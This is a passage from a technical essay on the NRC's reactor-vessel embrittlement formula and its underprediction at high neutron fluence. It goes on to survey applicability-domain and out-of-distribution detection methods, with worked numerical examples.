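These conditions define an applicability domain, the set of inputs for which the formula's stated accuracy is supposed to hold. An engineer may still make a prediction outside the domain but has to supply evidence for it, as a Swedish cable supplier does when exceeding the cap on acceleration.

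The limit on fluence is much weaker than it looks. The graph's axis ends at 10²⁰, and nothing in the guide ties that number to the highest fluence in the data. The old vessel's fluence is near 10²⁰, at the edge of the graph, so the guide would not require extra data for it. The formula also has no term for flux, so checking its inputs could not show that the vessel combines a high fluence with an unusually low flux.

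### What the newer measurements show

Rudland and colleagues, all NRC staff, compared the formula with a database compiled by the standards organisation ASTM International. The database contains 1,878 measured shifts from power reactors in 13 countries, more than ten times as many as the formula's developers had.

The formula's predictions for plates and forgings are accurate at low fluence. From about 3×10¹⁹, the measured shifts begin to exceed the predictions, and by 6×10¹⁹ the difference is statistically significant. At 10²⁰, the formula can underpredict the shift by up to 180 °F (100 °C), as David Rudland explained at NRC's *Public Meeting on Reactor Pressure Vessel Embrittlement Monitoring and Prediction* (2021). That is more than five times the 34 °F margin.

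For welds, the data at high fluence are too sparse to support a conclusion. A plot of the errors shows no downward trend for welds, but Rudland thought this was probably because there were so few measurements. The lack of a trend is therefore not reassuring, especially since a weld is the most vulnerable material in about half of American vessels.

The guide's error estimate is also too small. About 19 per cent of the measurements differ from the prediction by more than two of the guide's standard deviations, compared with about 5 per cent expected from a normal distribution. The standard deviation in the new database is about 20 per cent larger than the guide's, but this alone would raise the share to only about 10 per cent. Bias and occasional large errors presumably account for the rest.

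The problem mainly affects pressurised-water reactors, because the vessels of boiling-water reactors, the other American type, receive far fewer neutrons. Rudland and colleagues projected that within 80 years of operation, 60 per cent of the operating pressurised-water reactors would pass 3×10¹⁹, about 25 per cent would pass 6×10¹⁹, and 10 per cent would pass 8×10¹⁹. If the reactors ran for 100 years, half would pass 6×10¹⁹.

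### How much risk the error adds

To estimate the danger, the staff needed a more accurate prediction for comparison, so they chose E900-15, a formula that ASTM published in 2015. It has 32 fitted constants and uses temperature, manganese, phosphorus and the form of the steel in addition to copper, nickel and fluence. It fits the measurements better, especially above 3×10¹⁹. However, it too is a curve fitted to data. It has no term for flux, and there are few measurements near 10²⁰ to test it. The staff's estimates of risk depend on the formula being roughly accurate near that fluence.

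The staff applied both formulas to about 200 materials from 21 reactors, most of them older plants with high projected fluences. Switching to E900-15 raised the reference temperature by as much as 120 °F at the vessel's inner surface. For the materials that limit how each vessel may operate, the increase was at most about 60 °F for plates and forgings and 40 °F for welds. For many welds below a fluence of 4×10¹⁹, E900-15 gave a lower temperature than the older formula.

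One serious hazard is pressurised thermal shock, in which cold water suddenly chills a vessel that is still under pressure. The NRC's criterion is that a crack should go through the wall less than once in a million years (10⁻⁶ a year). With E900-15, the highest estimated frequency for any of the 21 reactors was 1.6×10⁻⁹ a year, several hundred times lower than the criterion.

The results for ordinary shutdowns were less reassuring. The staff simulated a pressurised-water reactor cooling as fast as its limits allow, with a crack a quarter of the way through the wall. An underprediction of 20 °F raised the probability of failure above one in a million. At the public meeting, Rudland added that in one such simulation an error of 50 °F raised the probability by a factor of a hundred or more, and an error of 150 °F by a factor of about a million. But deep cracks are rare, and so are cooldowns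 that follow the limit so closely. The staff therefore expected the yearly frequency of failure to stay below one in a million as long as the underprediction was under 100 °F.

This reassurance applies to the fleet in general. The staff had little information about the cracks and operating practices at particular plants, and thought the frequency could vary between plants by several orders of magnitude. If a plant had tested its steel only at low fluence, its prediction could be more than 150 °F too low after 80 years, and the frequency might then exceed the criterion. The staff had no evidence that any plant exceeded the criterion, and they expressed high confidence that operating reactors were safe.

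Individual plants also depart from the average trend. Rudland and colleagues plotted the errors for three American reactors. As fluence rose, the formula increasingly overpredicted at the first and increasingly underpredicted at the second. It overpredicted throughout at the third. The staff did not know why the trends differed. If the first or third plant stopped testing, its operator might reasonably conclude that the formula was safe for that vessel, but could be wrong by up to 180 °F at high fluence.

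### Surveillance capsules and their deferral

A plant can use surveillance capsules to check the formula against its own steel. A typical programme has three to five capsules, each holding small bars of the vessel's materials. They sit closer to the core than the vessel wall does, so they usually accumulate fluence faster. The operator periodically removes a capsule, and a laboratory breaks the bars with a swinging hammer at a range of temperatures. The shift is the rise in the temperature at which a bar absorbs 41 joules as it breaks.

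A capsule that receives neutrons at twice the wall's rate reaches the wall's 40-year fluence in 20 years. This gives the operator time to adjust if the faster exposure causes about the same damage.

With two or more credible sets of results, an operator can fit the formula to the plant's own data. If F is the second part of the formula, the guide's least-squares method gives a new chemistry factor:

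$$CF = \frac{\sum \Delta T_i F_i}{\sum F_i^2}$$

This moves the whole curve up or down but cannot change its shape. The measurements must also lie close to the fitted curve to count as credible, normally within 28 °F for welds and 17 °F for plates and forgings.

The NRC's staff worked through what could happen at a plant with four early capsule results. Fitting the formula to them gave a shift of about 230 °F at 10²⁰. If later capsules showed the underprediction seen elsewhere, the true shift would be about 150 °F higher. Because the curve has the wrong shape, adding those later results and fitting again would still leave it about 75 °F too low. The new measurements, though accurate, would lie so far from the curve that the data would count as not credible under the guide, and the operator would return to the general formula.

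Many operators have also postponed the tests that could reveal the problem. The regulations rely on a 1982 ASTM standard written for plants with 40-year lives. Under that standard, operators remove the last capsule when its fluence is between one and two times the vessel's end-of-life fluence, and they may then store it without testing it. Extending a licence from 40 to 60 or 80 years raises the end-of-life fluence, so operators can remove the capsule later. On this reading, a plant with an 80-year licence could leave its last capsule in place until it reached the fluence the vessel would reach in 160 years.

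The NRC's staff have little power to object to delays. In a 1997 decision about the Perry plant, the Commission limited them to checking whether a new schedule conforms to the standard, so they cannot judge whether the delay makes technical sense. Guidance for 80-year licences calls for a test at the final fluence or above and rules out further postponement. But it is not a regulation, and some operators changed their schedules before they applied for renewal. One plant had planned to test its fifth capsule in about 2009 but moved the date four times, to about 2025.

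Rudland and colleagues describe another case, which they call Plant B. Its tested capsules reach only the fluence the vessel had after about 25 years, and all of them lie in the range where the formula works well. The formula begins to underpredict near the vessel's 60-year fluence, and the 80-year fluence is well past that point. The next test is due at the 80-year fluence. Until then, good agreement with the existing results can't show whether the formula works in the range the vessel is entering, just as a good score on a random test can't show whether a model works on inputs outside its data.

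Waiting to test a capsule can be justified, because a plant has few of them and one that stays in the reactor longer provides a measurement at a fluence where data are scarce. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the utilities, reviewed every pressurised-water reactor's schedule in 2011 and recommended changes to obtain more such measurements. Following that advice, Duke Energy promised to test a capsule from its Robinson plant at 8×10¹⁹, the vessel's projected 80-year fluence. By the summer of 2021, American laboratories had tested 48 capsules above 3×10¹⁹, but only four above 8×10¹⁹. Deferral does the most harm when it leaves decades without a test, or when the operator ends up storing the capsule instead of testing it.

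EPRI is also producing new high-fluence data. Its engineers took the broken halves of bars from earlier tests, welded new ends onto them and placed them in capsules in two reactors for about ten more years. The operators plan to remove the two capsules in 2027 and 2028, when the samples should have reached fluences of 4.5×10¹⁹ to 1.2×10²⁰. EPRI expects 24 new measurements of the shift. During these ten years the flux is about 1.2×10¹¹, four times that of the old vessel, so the results will test the formula at the right fluence but at too high a flux.

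### The case for and against a new rule

In 2020, the NRC decided not to replace the formula because its staff had estimated that keeping it added little risk. The staff changed their view after considering the formula together with the deferred capsules. Either problem alone seemed minor, but an operator with an inaccurate formula and no recent tests could not know how large the formula's error was.

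On 8 March 2022, the staff asked the commissioners to approve a rule change in the paper SECY-22-0019. Their preferred option, Alternative 2, would require more capsule tests during long-term operation. It would also change how the formula depends on fluence, but only for vessels with high fluence.

Supporters argue that the present rules let the safety margin shrink while uncertainty grows. The limits on pressure and temperature are deliberately conservative, but they assume an accurate estimate of embrittlement, so every degree of underprediction reduces that margin. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-22-0019*, Crowell also notes that the staff expected the problem to affect their confidence in some vessels about ten years after the 2022 paper, and that capsule data take years to collect.

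Paul Gunter of the campaign group Beyond Nuclear raised a different objection to waiting at the 2021 meeting. He complained that the NRC was renewing licences while still working out how to correct its predictions, which he compared to "paving the road as you travel". The public can challenge a plant's ageing programme during licence renewal, but that opportunity may have passed by the time the new rule arrives.

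The main argument against a broad change is that few plants need one. EPRI's Elliot Long made this case at the same meeting, using the guide's own formula for how neutrons weaken inside the wall:

$$f = f_{\text{surface}}\,e^{-0.24x}$$

where x is the depth in inches. Limits for ordinary heating and cooling depend partly on the fluence a quarter of the way through the wall. In one common design, that point is about 2.1 inches deep, and the surface has to receive almost 10²⁰ before the steel there reaches 6×10¹⁹. Of the six pressurised-water reactors that had applied to run for 80 years, only one would ever get that far, after about 65 years at full power.

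Long's calculation shows that the problem is less urgent than the surface fluences suggest, but the problem remains. Thermal shock assessments use the fluence at the inner surface, where the steel passes 6×10¹⁹ earlier. The formula also begins to underpredict at half that fluence. For a plant whose steel departs from the average, the formula could be substantially wrong before the trend becomes statistically significant in the whole database.

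If a new formula applied to every plant, operators would have to work within a narrower range of pressures and temperatures wherever it overpredicted embrittlement, with no gain in safety. This is a good reason to confine the change to high-fluence vessels, as Hanson (2022) argued in *Chairman Hanson's Comments on SECY-22-0019* when he voted for Alternative 2.

Deciding which formula to adopt is harder. One NRC regulation contains the 1988 formula, so correcting the formula requires amending the regulation. Another fixed formula could become outdated in the same way, and EPRI's new capsules could show within a few years that E900-15 also needs revision. Marzano (2025), in *Commissioner Marzano Vote Comments on SECY-22-0019*, therefore asked the staff not to tie operators to a single model unnecessarily. But an operator with a choice might pick whichever approved formula gives the smallest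 shift. Test results at the relevant fluence would limit that freedom.

The requirement for more tests is the better-supported half of the proposal, because plants differ for reasons nobody has explained and a better average curve cannot correct for those differences. But more testing will not be enough if the guide keeps its present curve, because the guide's credibility test could reject the results that show the curve is wrong.

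### A decision without a schedule

The Commission took more than three years to respond. Hanson voted in October 2022, but NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2025) dates the remaining votes to April 2024, April 2025 and July 2025. On 15 July 2025, the Commission endorsed Alternative 2.

About a week later, the NRC rejected a 2019 petition from NuScale Power, which designs small reactors, to allow wider use of E900-15. NuScale's vessel would run cooler than 525 °F, where the 1988 guide calls for a correction. The usual correction adds one degree of shift for each degree of lower temperature. NuScale considered this excessive and wanted to use E900-15 instead.

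The NRC replied in *Alternative Method for Calculating Embrittlement for Steel Reactor Vessels* (2025) that the database behind the E900-15 formula contains few measurements at NuScale's planned temperature. The formula also lacks a procedure for checking predictions against a plant's own capsules. It would also need further work to suit other advanced reactors, which would run at much higher temperatures than the data cover.

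The denial is consistent with the decision to revise the rules for high fluence, because E900-15 can be more accurate for ordinary reactors and still have little support at an unusual temperature. The NRC judged the request by where the measurements lie, which the 1988 fluence limit does not reflect. It is less clear that the old formula has better support at that temperature. The NRC had accepted the old formula, with the correction, for NuScale's design after comparing the result with published information, and it found nothing in the petition to show that this approach was too cautious.

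The NRC staff released a white paper with preliminary ideas for the new rule on 2 June 2026. Two weeks later, Poehler (2026), in *Reactor Pressure Vessel Embrittlement Rulemaking*, reported that the NRC had not yet set a schedule and would have to coordinate the work with other high-priority rules. The agency scheduled a public meeting for 17 November 2026 on alternative formulas, more flexible capsule programmes and direct measurements of how well irradiated steel resists cracking.

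The Commission has also told the staff to explore whether artificial intelligence could analyse the existing embrittlement data, as a supplement to future samples. Machine-learning models such as the ensemble of Jacobs and colleagues already analyse such data. They cannot replace the missing measurements, but they offer ways to judge how far a new case lies from existing measurements, using several inputs at once.

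## Measuring distance from the data: applicability-domain methods

Stating a model's domain became common practice in chemistry, where regulators have far more substances to assess than they can test. A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) predicts a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity or solubility in water, from its molecular structure.

In November 2004, a joint meeting of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for using QSARs in regulation. A model should have a defined endpoint (the property it predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, suitable measures of how well it fits and predicts, and, if possible, an explanation in terms of mechanism. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) defines the domain as the range of structures and responses in which the model predicts with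 a given reliability. Developers may choose how to draw the boundary. A narrower domain generally gives a better accuracy figure, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing the boundary.

The framework came about because regulators found that a valid model can still produce an unacceptable prediction. They now assess each prediction as well as the model. The inputs must be correct, the substance must lie within the model's domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the result must suit the decision. For example, a predicted solubility of 0.09 milligrams per litre with high uncertainty can't settle whether a substance is below a legal limit of 0.10. Assessors rate their uncertainty about each item on a checklist as low, medium or high, and generally accept a prediction if the overall uncertainty is low or medium. According to ECHA, the European Union's chemicals agency, the framework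 records what the agency learned from ten years of evaluating QSAR results. The second edition, OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2024), adds a reporting format for results that combine several predictions.

If a substance is clearly outside the domain, assessors should disregard the prediction unless someone can justify keeping it, for instance because nobody can run the test and a number is still needed. If it is near the boundary, they examine the prediction's reliability in more detail, including how well the model predicts similar substances, before deciding. New measurements on similar substances can make a prediction from outside the domain usable, because the boundary reflects the data available when the developers built the model.

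The OECD also warns about models that search a molecule for fragments known to be harmful. Such a model predicts no effect when it finds none of them, but the molecule may contain a harmful fragment that the model does not cover. Without a domain check, a user cannot tell whether the molecule is harmless or contains fragments outside the model's coverage.

### Ranges, hulls, leverage and neighbours

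An invented data set of twelve steel samples illustrates how the simpler distance measures work. Each sample is described only by the base-10 logarithms of its flux and fluence. There are two samples at each log flux of 10, 10.5, 11, 11.5, 12 and 12.5, one with a log fluence 0.1 above the line 18.6 + 0.6(log flux − 10) and one 0.1 below it, so the samples form a narrow, rising band. The query, the case to be predicted, has a log flux of 10.5 and a log fluence of 20.0, which are roughly the old vessel's conditions.

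The check that takes the least computation compares each input with its minimum and maximum in the data, so it requires storing only two numbers per variable. The samples cover log fluxes from 10 to 12.5 and log fluences from 18.5 to 20.2. The query passes because both of its values fall within these ranges, even though the combination is unusual.

Range checks can work better if the limits depend on where the model makes mistakes. Panapitiya and Saldanha (2023), in *Outlier-Based Domain of Applicability Identification for Materials Property Prediction Models*, trained a solubility model 1,000 times on random parts of a set of 20,229 molecules. They labelled the fifth of the molecules with the largest or most erratic errors as outliers. Then they looked for molecular properties that took more extreme values among the outliers and set a limit on each. On 1,641 new molecules, applying 21 of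 these limits excluded 10.6 per cent of them and reduced the typical error from 1.04 to 0.90. Removing the same number of molecules at random made no difference. But each limit applies to a single property, so the method would still miss an unusual combination of ordinary values.

The convex hull does detect the combination. At a log flux of 10.5, the hull of the twelve samples ends at a log fluence of 19.0, and the query has ten times that fluence. The hull is easy to compute for two inputs but not for many. With m inputs and n samples, the number of faces can grow as fast as $n^{m/2}$ (with the exponent rounded down), which is about 10¹³ for 2,000 samples and nine inputs. Linear programming can check whether the query is a weighted average of the samples with less computation.

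Leverage comes from linear regression:

$$h = x^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x$$

Each row of X holds a 1 for the constant term, followed by one sample's inputs, and x is the same kind of row for the query. In a linear model, the variance of the fitted value at x is the leverage h times the variance of the noise in the data. The samples' own leverages always average p/n, where p is the number of coefficients and n is the number of samples, so the average here is 3/12, or 0.25. Analysts commonly set the warning level at three times the average, 3p/n, or 0.75 here.

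The query's leverage is about 10.2, while no sample has a leverage above 0.35. Almost all of the query's leverage comes from its position across the band. It lies 1.1 above the central line and the samples lie only 0.1 from that line, so this part is 1.1² divided by the samples' total squared deviation of 0.12, or 10.08. The constant term adds 0.08 and the query's position along the band adds 0.06. At this flux, leverage would exceed the warning level above a log fluence of 19.17, which is only slightly higher than the highest sample.

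Computing leverage requires inverting only one small matrix, but it treats the data as a single elliptical cloud. If the samples formed a ring, the empty centre would have the lowest leverage. For a neural network, leverage no longer gives the variance of the prediction, although it can still measure distance.

Nearest-neighbour distance requires no assumption about the shape of the data. The sample closest to the query is at (11, 19.3), a distance of √(0.5² + 0.7²), or 0.86, whereas each sample's nearest neighbour is 0.2 away. The computer has to compare the query with every sample, which is quick for a few thousand samples. Choosing the distance above which to flag a query is harder. A limit of 0.2 would flag a query in the middle of the band, halfway between two flux levels, because its nearest sample is 0.25 away. The samples come in close pairs, so the spacing within a pair is smaller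 than the gaps across which the model can safely interpolate.

A single stray sample can also make the region around it look well covered. Averaging the distances to several neighbours reduces this problem.

These methods are still in everyday use. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a software library for chemists, includes eleven applicability-domain methods, including ones based on ranges, hulls, leverage and nearest neighbours.

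### Kernel density and a threshold based on errors

Kernel density estimation replaces each sample with a small hill, called a kernel, and adds up the hills. The total is high where samples are plentiful and low where they are sparse. This method can capture rings, gaps and separate clusters in the data, which leverage and the hull cannot. The width of the hills, called the bandwidth, determines how far each sample's influence extends.

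Schultz and colleagues first rescale every input to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. They use the Epanechnikov kernel, which falls to exactly zero at one bandwidth from the sample, and an automatic rule sets a single bandwidth from the distances between neighbouring samples. They turn the density into a dissimilarity score:

$$d = 1-\frac{\mathrm{KDE}(x)}{\max_{a}\,\mathrm{KDE}(a)}$$

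KDE(x) is the estimated density at the query, and the denominator is the highest density at any training sample. A score of 0 means the query is in the densest part of the data, and a score of 1 means it lies outside every kernel.

After rescaling, the query in the invented data is 1.40 from its nearest sample. With a bandwidth of 0.65, no kernel reaches that far, so d is 1. A query with a log fluence of 19.5 at the same flux is only half as far from the data, but its d is also 1, so the score can't be used to tell a case just beyond the data from one far beyond them.

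Schultz and colleagues set the maximum acceptable score based on how well the model performs. They repeatedly train the model on part of the data and test it on the rest, sometimes leaving out whole clusters so that some test cases are unfamiliar. They sort the test cases by d into ten groups of about equal size and calculate two quantities for each group.

One measure is the typical error divided by the standard deviation of the training outcomes. Always predicting the average would give a value of 1, so groups below 1 count as in domain. The other measure tests the quality of the error bars. It divides each actual error by the error that the model estimated for it. If the error bars are right, these ratios should follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mismatch is the area between the cumulative curve of the observed ratios and that of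 the standard normal. A group counts as in domain if this area is smaller than it would be for a constant prediction with a constant error bar.

Each quantity then gets its own threshold on d, set at the value that gives the highest F1 score. The F1 score combines precision (the share of cases labelled in domain that really are) and recall (the share of truly in-domain cases that get the label), and is 1 when both are perfect. The software classifies a new case from its inputs alone, by computing d and comparing it with the stored thresholds.

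The tests used five data sets: 408 values for atoms diffusing through metals, 2,049 irradiated reactor steels, the strengths of 312 steels, 6,252 superconductors and an artificial data set. Pairing each with four types of model (random forests and ensembles of neural networks, support vector machines or linear regressions) gave 20 cases.

For the errors of single predictions, F1 was above 0.7 in 18 of the 20 cases. An individual error is partly luck, so no measure of distance could predict it perfectly. For the average error of a group, the threshold separated good groups from bad ones perfectly in 16 cases. This result is less impressive than it sounds because there were few groups, and Schultz and colleagues chose and scored the threshold on the same ones, which they acknowledge can lead to overfitting. The results for error bars were weaker, with F1 above 0.7 in 11 cases.

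The reactor steels show why the two thresholds should be separate. For the neural-network ensemble, the group errors stayed below the limit up to a d of about 1.00, but the error bars did so only up to 0.92. About 64 per cent of the groups were in domain by the first standard and 43 per cent by the second. Between the two thresholds, the model still predicts better than simply using the average, but its error bars are worse than a constant error bar. An engineer who uses the error bar to set a safety margin should therefore apply the stricter threshold.

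The method also separated the reactor steels perfectly from 15 foreign alloys, including brass and several aluminium alloys, but this was an easy test. The foreign alloys had no recorded flux or fluence, so the researchers assigned them the average values from the reactor data. The result therefore does not show that the score can identify ordinary vessel steel with an unusual combination of flux and fluence.

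For single predictions, the best threshold rounded to 1.00 in 18 of the 20 cases. With this kernel, d is below 1 exactly when the nearest training sample is less than one bandwidth away. So the density method often works almost like a nearest-neighbour rule with an automatically set distance limit. The full density matters more for error bars, where the thresholds were often lower.

Requiring predictions only to beat the average is also a weak test for a reactor vessel. Jacobs, Schultz and colleagues fitted a random forest to 4,535 measurements of the embrittlement shift in *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024). Its typical error was 13.3 °C, or 0.289 of the measurements' standard deviation, which is therefore about 46 °C. A group of predictions with a typical error of 45 °C would still count as in domain, although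 the NRC's margin for a plate can be as small as 19 °C.

Users can demand more accuracy, but this shrinks the domain. When Schultz and colleagues lowered the permitted error on the artificial data to a quarter of its original value, the threshold on d fell from 1.00 to 0.74, and precision remained high at 0.97. When they lowered it to a hundredth, precision fell to 0.19, because almost every prediction exceeded the permitted error and those that met it did so mostly by chance.

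Jacobs, Schultz and colleagues applied the method to 33 material properties. It classified more than 80 per cent of test cases correctly for 30 properties when they judged by error, and for 25 when they judged by error bars. They then screened 19 million candidate materials for fuel cells. The domain check removed about half of them, including 517,000 that the model had predicted to be stable. Later, only 177 of 12,530 promising candidates were in domain for thermal expansion, a property with 137 training measurements. A strict check can therefore leave very few candidates, and taking more measurements may be the only way to increase that number.

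*Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) used the same method in a search for materials that hold their electrons unusually tightly or loosely. There too, the predictions and their error bars became less reliable as the density score rose. The method's single bandwidth may still be too narrow where data are sparse and too wide where they are dense. A method described in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) instead chooses the number of neighbours separately for each query. The resulting density was related to the model's errors and to the disagreement within an ensemble.

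### The area of applicability

Environmental scientists face the same problem when they draw maps. They train a model on field samples, such as counts of soil worms, and predict the value for every point on a continent, including points in climates with no samples. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed marking the "area of applicability", the part of the map where the error measured in testing can be expected to apply on average.

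They standardise the inputs and multiply each by its importance to the model, so that differences in important variables count for more. One way to measure importance is to shuffle a variable's values and see how much the error grows. With weights $w_j$, the distance between points a and b is

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\,(a_j-b_j)^2}$$

The dissimilarity index is the distance from the query to its nearest training sample, divided by the average distance between all pairs of training samples. An index of 0 means that the query matches a sample exactly.

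The limit comes from cross-validation, which divides the data into parts, called folds, and predicts each fold with a model trained on the others. For every training sample, Meyer and Pebesma calculate the index using only samples from other folds. This gives the distances over which the model has been tested. Their original limit was the 95th percentile of these values.

They chose that percentile using 972 simulated mapping tasks, for which they knew the true value at every location. The actual error differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average inside the area, but was considerably higher outside it. The usual software now sets the limit at the largest index in the training data after removing outliers.

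For the query in the invented data, with equal weights, the average distance between samples is 1.79 and the index is 1.40/1.79, or 0.78. If each sample is its own fold, the limit is 0.21. If the two samples at each flux level share a fold, every prediction relies on samples from other flux levels, and the limit rises to 0.46. The query is outside the area in both cases. A point at the same flux with a log fluence of 19.3 (twice the highest sampled fluence) has an index of 0.32, so it is outside the area when each sample is its own fold but inside when samples at the same flux level share one.

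This is less arbitrary than it looks, because the harder test will usually produce a larger error figure, which then applies to the larger area. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) explains how to combine several cross-validation schemes and estimate an expected error for each value of the index. An engineer can then see how reliability gradually declines within the area, as well as whether a case falls inside it.

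The index still depends on a single nearest sample. *Estimation of local training data point densities* (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts how many training samples lie within the limit. A query with ten such samples is better supported than a query with one, even if their nearest samples are equally close. Counting also avoids full density estimation, which becomes impractical with many variables. In simulated maps of Europe, predictions were more accurate where the count was higher, and the count provided information that the distance to the nearest sample did not.

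Those simulations also show why a single overall error figure is not enough for a map. With 100 randomly placed samples, cross-validation estimated a typical error of 0.05, but the true typical error across the whole map was 0.10.

### Choices that decide the outcome

Scaling is one of the most consequential choices. If an analyst used raw flux and fluence instead of their logarithms, fluence would dominate the distance because its values are tens of millions of times larger. The query would then be almost no distance from the sample at (12.5, 20.0), which has the same fluence but a hundred times the flux. Standardising the logarithms avoids this, but it makes (11.5, 19.6) the nearest sample, instead of (11, 19.3) as with unstandardised logarithms. Leverage does not depend on units or standardisation, though taking logarithms does change it.

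Irrelevant variables make all samples look almost equally far away. The squared difference between two unrelated standardised values averages 2, so adding twenty irrelevant variables to the invented data would add about 40 to every squared distance. The query's distance to its nearest sample would rise from 1.40 to about 6.5, and the distance within a typical pair of samples from 0.38 to about 6.3, so the unusual case would hardly stand out. The effect can be smaller in practice. When Schultz and colleagues increased the number of inputs for the diffusion data from 25 to as many as 1,000, F1 fell by only about 0.09. They recommend selecting a modest number of inputs first.

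Weighting by importance reduces the effect of irrelevant variables, but it can also hide a relevant one. In the invented data, flux and fluence have a correlation of 0.98. A model can get nearly all its accuracy from fluence, so shuffling flux would barely affect its error, and flux could receive a weight close to zero. If the weight were exactly zero, the query's index would be 0, because one sample has the same fluence as the query, and the check would fail to flag a combination it should flag. The weight is low because the data contain little information about the separate effect of flux, which may still be large. Engineers can correct for this by setting the weights themselves, and *waywiser* (2023), another software package for such maps, accepts importance scores from any source.

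Compressing the inputs can also hide a query's distance from the data. Principal component analysis replaces the variables with a few combinations of them that capture most of their variation. In the invented data, a single combination, which measures position along the band, captures 99 per cent of the variation. The query is far from the band but near the middle of its length, so it would look typical if only that combination were kept.

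Many models learn their own features, and researchers now measure distances in those too. *A Simple and Scalable Kernel Density Approach for Reliable Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) does this for simulations of atoms, such as water moving through a porous mineral. The method takes descriptors from a large pretrained model, compresses them by principal component analysis and estimates the density from the nearest neighbours. In *Area of Applicability for Deep Learning* (2026), Görgen, Heilig and colleagues are investigating when learned features give a reliable area of applicability for models that interpret satellite images. Such features can remove irrelevant detail, but a network learns them from the same data as its predictions. They may not separate flux from fluence if the data never did. Detectors that rely on a network's outputs and internal activity have the same problem.

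Distance measures can't account for variables that nobody recorded, such as the steel's strength before irradiation, and analysts can cause the same problem by removing variables. For their tests of prediction error on reactor steels, Schultz and colleagues dropped the columns for elements that none of the steels contained, such as cobalt. This was sensible for prediction, since a model can't learn anything from a column of zeros. But a new steel containing cobalt would then look ordinary, because the distance calculation would leave out its cobalt content. Filling in missing values has a similar effect. If a vessel's flux is unknown and an analyst substitutes the average, the vessel looks more typical than it may be.

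A range check on the discarded columns would detect the cobalt with almost no extra work. Written restrictions, such as the NRC's list of permitted steel grades, can help with properties that nobody measured. A steel's grade gives an engineer some information about how it was made that its copper and nickel content does not. The OECD likewise asks assessors to check a model's list of known limitations as well as its numerical domain. A substance from an excluded class should fail even if all its measured properties are within range.

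## Using the model's own signals: out-of-distribution detection

Distance from the data is easiest to measure when a few inputs, such as flux and fluence, describe each case. A photograph prepared for an image classifier typically consists of about 150,000 numbers, and two pictures of the same cat can differ in nearly all of them. Image-classification researchers therefore look for signs of an unfamiliar input in the model's outputs and internal activity. They call this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, because the aim is to decide whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data.

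A detector computes a familiarity score for each input and flags the input if the score falls below a threshold. Many popular detectors work on an already trained model and need no examples of out-of-distribution inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) describes this as a practical advantage, since nobody knows before deployment what those inputs will be.

### Confidence, energy and feature distance

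The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The simplest detector, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016, uses the highest of these probabilities as the familiarity score. It assumes that a well-trained network assigns familiar inputs clearly to one class but gives the classes similar probabilities when an input is foreign (Diers and Pigorsch, 2022, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*).

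Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose that a network trained on cats and dogs gives a cat photograph logits of 8 for cat and 2 for dog, and gives an airplane 4 and −2. The difference is 6 in both cases, so the network is 99.75 per cent confident both times. The airplane's logits are lower overall, which softmax ignores. The energy score, introduced in 2020, keeps that information:

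$$E(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The energy is −8.0 for the cat and −4.0 for the airplane, and an input with higher energy counts as less familiar. This helps only if out-of-distribution inputs produce lower logits, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure that they do.

Other detectors measure distance, but in the network's features, the activities in the layer just before the logits. For the Mahalanobis detector of 2018, an analyst runs the training images through the network and computes the average features $\mu_c$ of each class c, and a matrix Σ that describes how features vary around those averages. A new input with features h(x) then gets the distance to the nearest class:

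$$D(x) = \min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix scales the distance relative to normal variation. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a displacement of 0.5 adds 0.25 to D in the first and 25 in the second. Leverage uses the same kind of elliptical distance, but measures it from a single centre using the original inputs. A later variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to the centre of the whole training set to reduce the influence of features that have little to do with the classes.

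### Why an ensemble can agree and be wrong

Several models trained for the same task provide another signal, their disagreement. For M classifiers with probabilities $p_m$ and average $\bar p$, the uncertainty splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I$$

H is the entropy, which is zero when a prediction puts all its probability on one class and one bit when it is split evenly between two. If two models both give a blurred photograph even odds of being a cat or a dog, the total is one bit, all in the first term. If one model gives cat a probability of 1 and the other gives dog a probability of 1, the total is still one bit, but all in I, the disagreement. An ensemble can therefore distinguish an ambiguous photograph from one that its members classify differently. If both models give an airplane a probability of 1 of being a dog, every term is zero even though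 both are wrong.

The same thing happens when models predict a quantity. Suppose that an outcome rises by 10 °C per unit of exposure up to an exposure of 10, and by 30 °C per unit after that because a second process begins. An analyst has one measurement at each whole number from 0 to 10, with random errors of about 2 °C, and fits straight lines to many resampled versions of the data. At an exposure of 15, the lines predict about 150 °C, and the standard deviation of their predictions is roughly

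$$2\sqrt{\frac{1}{11}+\frac{(15-5)^2}{110}} = 2\ ^\circ\mathrm{C}$$

where 5 is the average exposure and 110 is the sum of the squared deviations from it. The true outcome is 250 °C, so the error is fifty times the disagreement. Taking four measurements at each exposure would halve the disagreement and leave the error at 100 °C.

More flexible models would disagree more, but only over the shapes that their training procedure produces, which may not include the true bend. The ten embrittlement networks share their inputs, design and most of their data. Jacobs and colleagues rescaled the networks' disagreement to match known errors, but the errors at the old vessel's flux and fluence are unknown.

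### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model estimates the probability density p(x) of the inputs without using the outcomes. A kernel density estimate is a simple example, and for photographs researchers use large neural networks such as diffusion models. A low density is supposed to mean that the input is unlike the training data.

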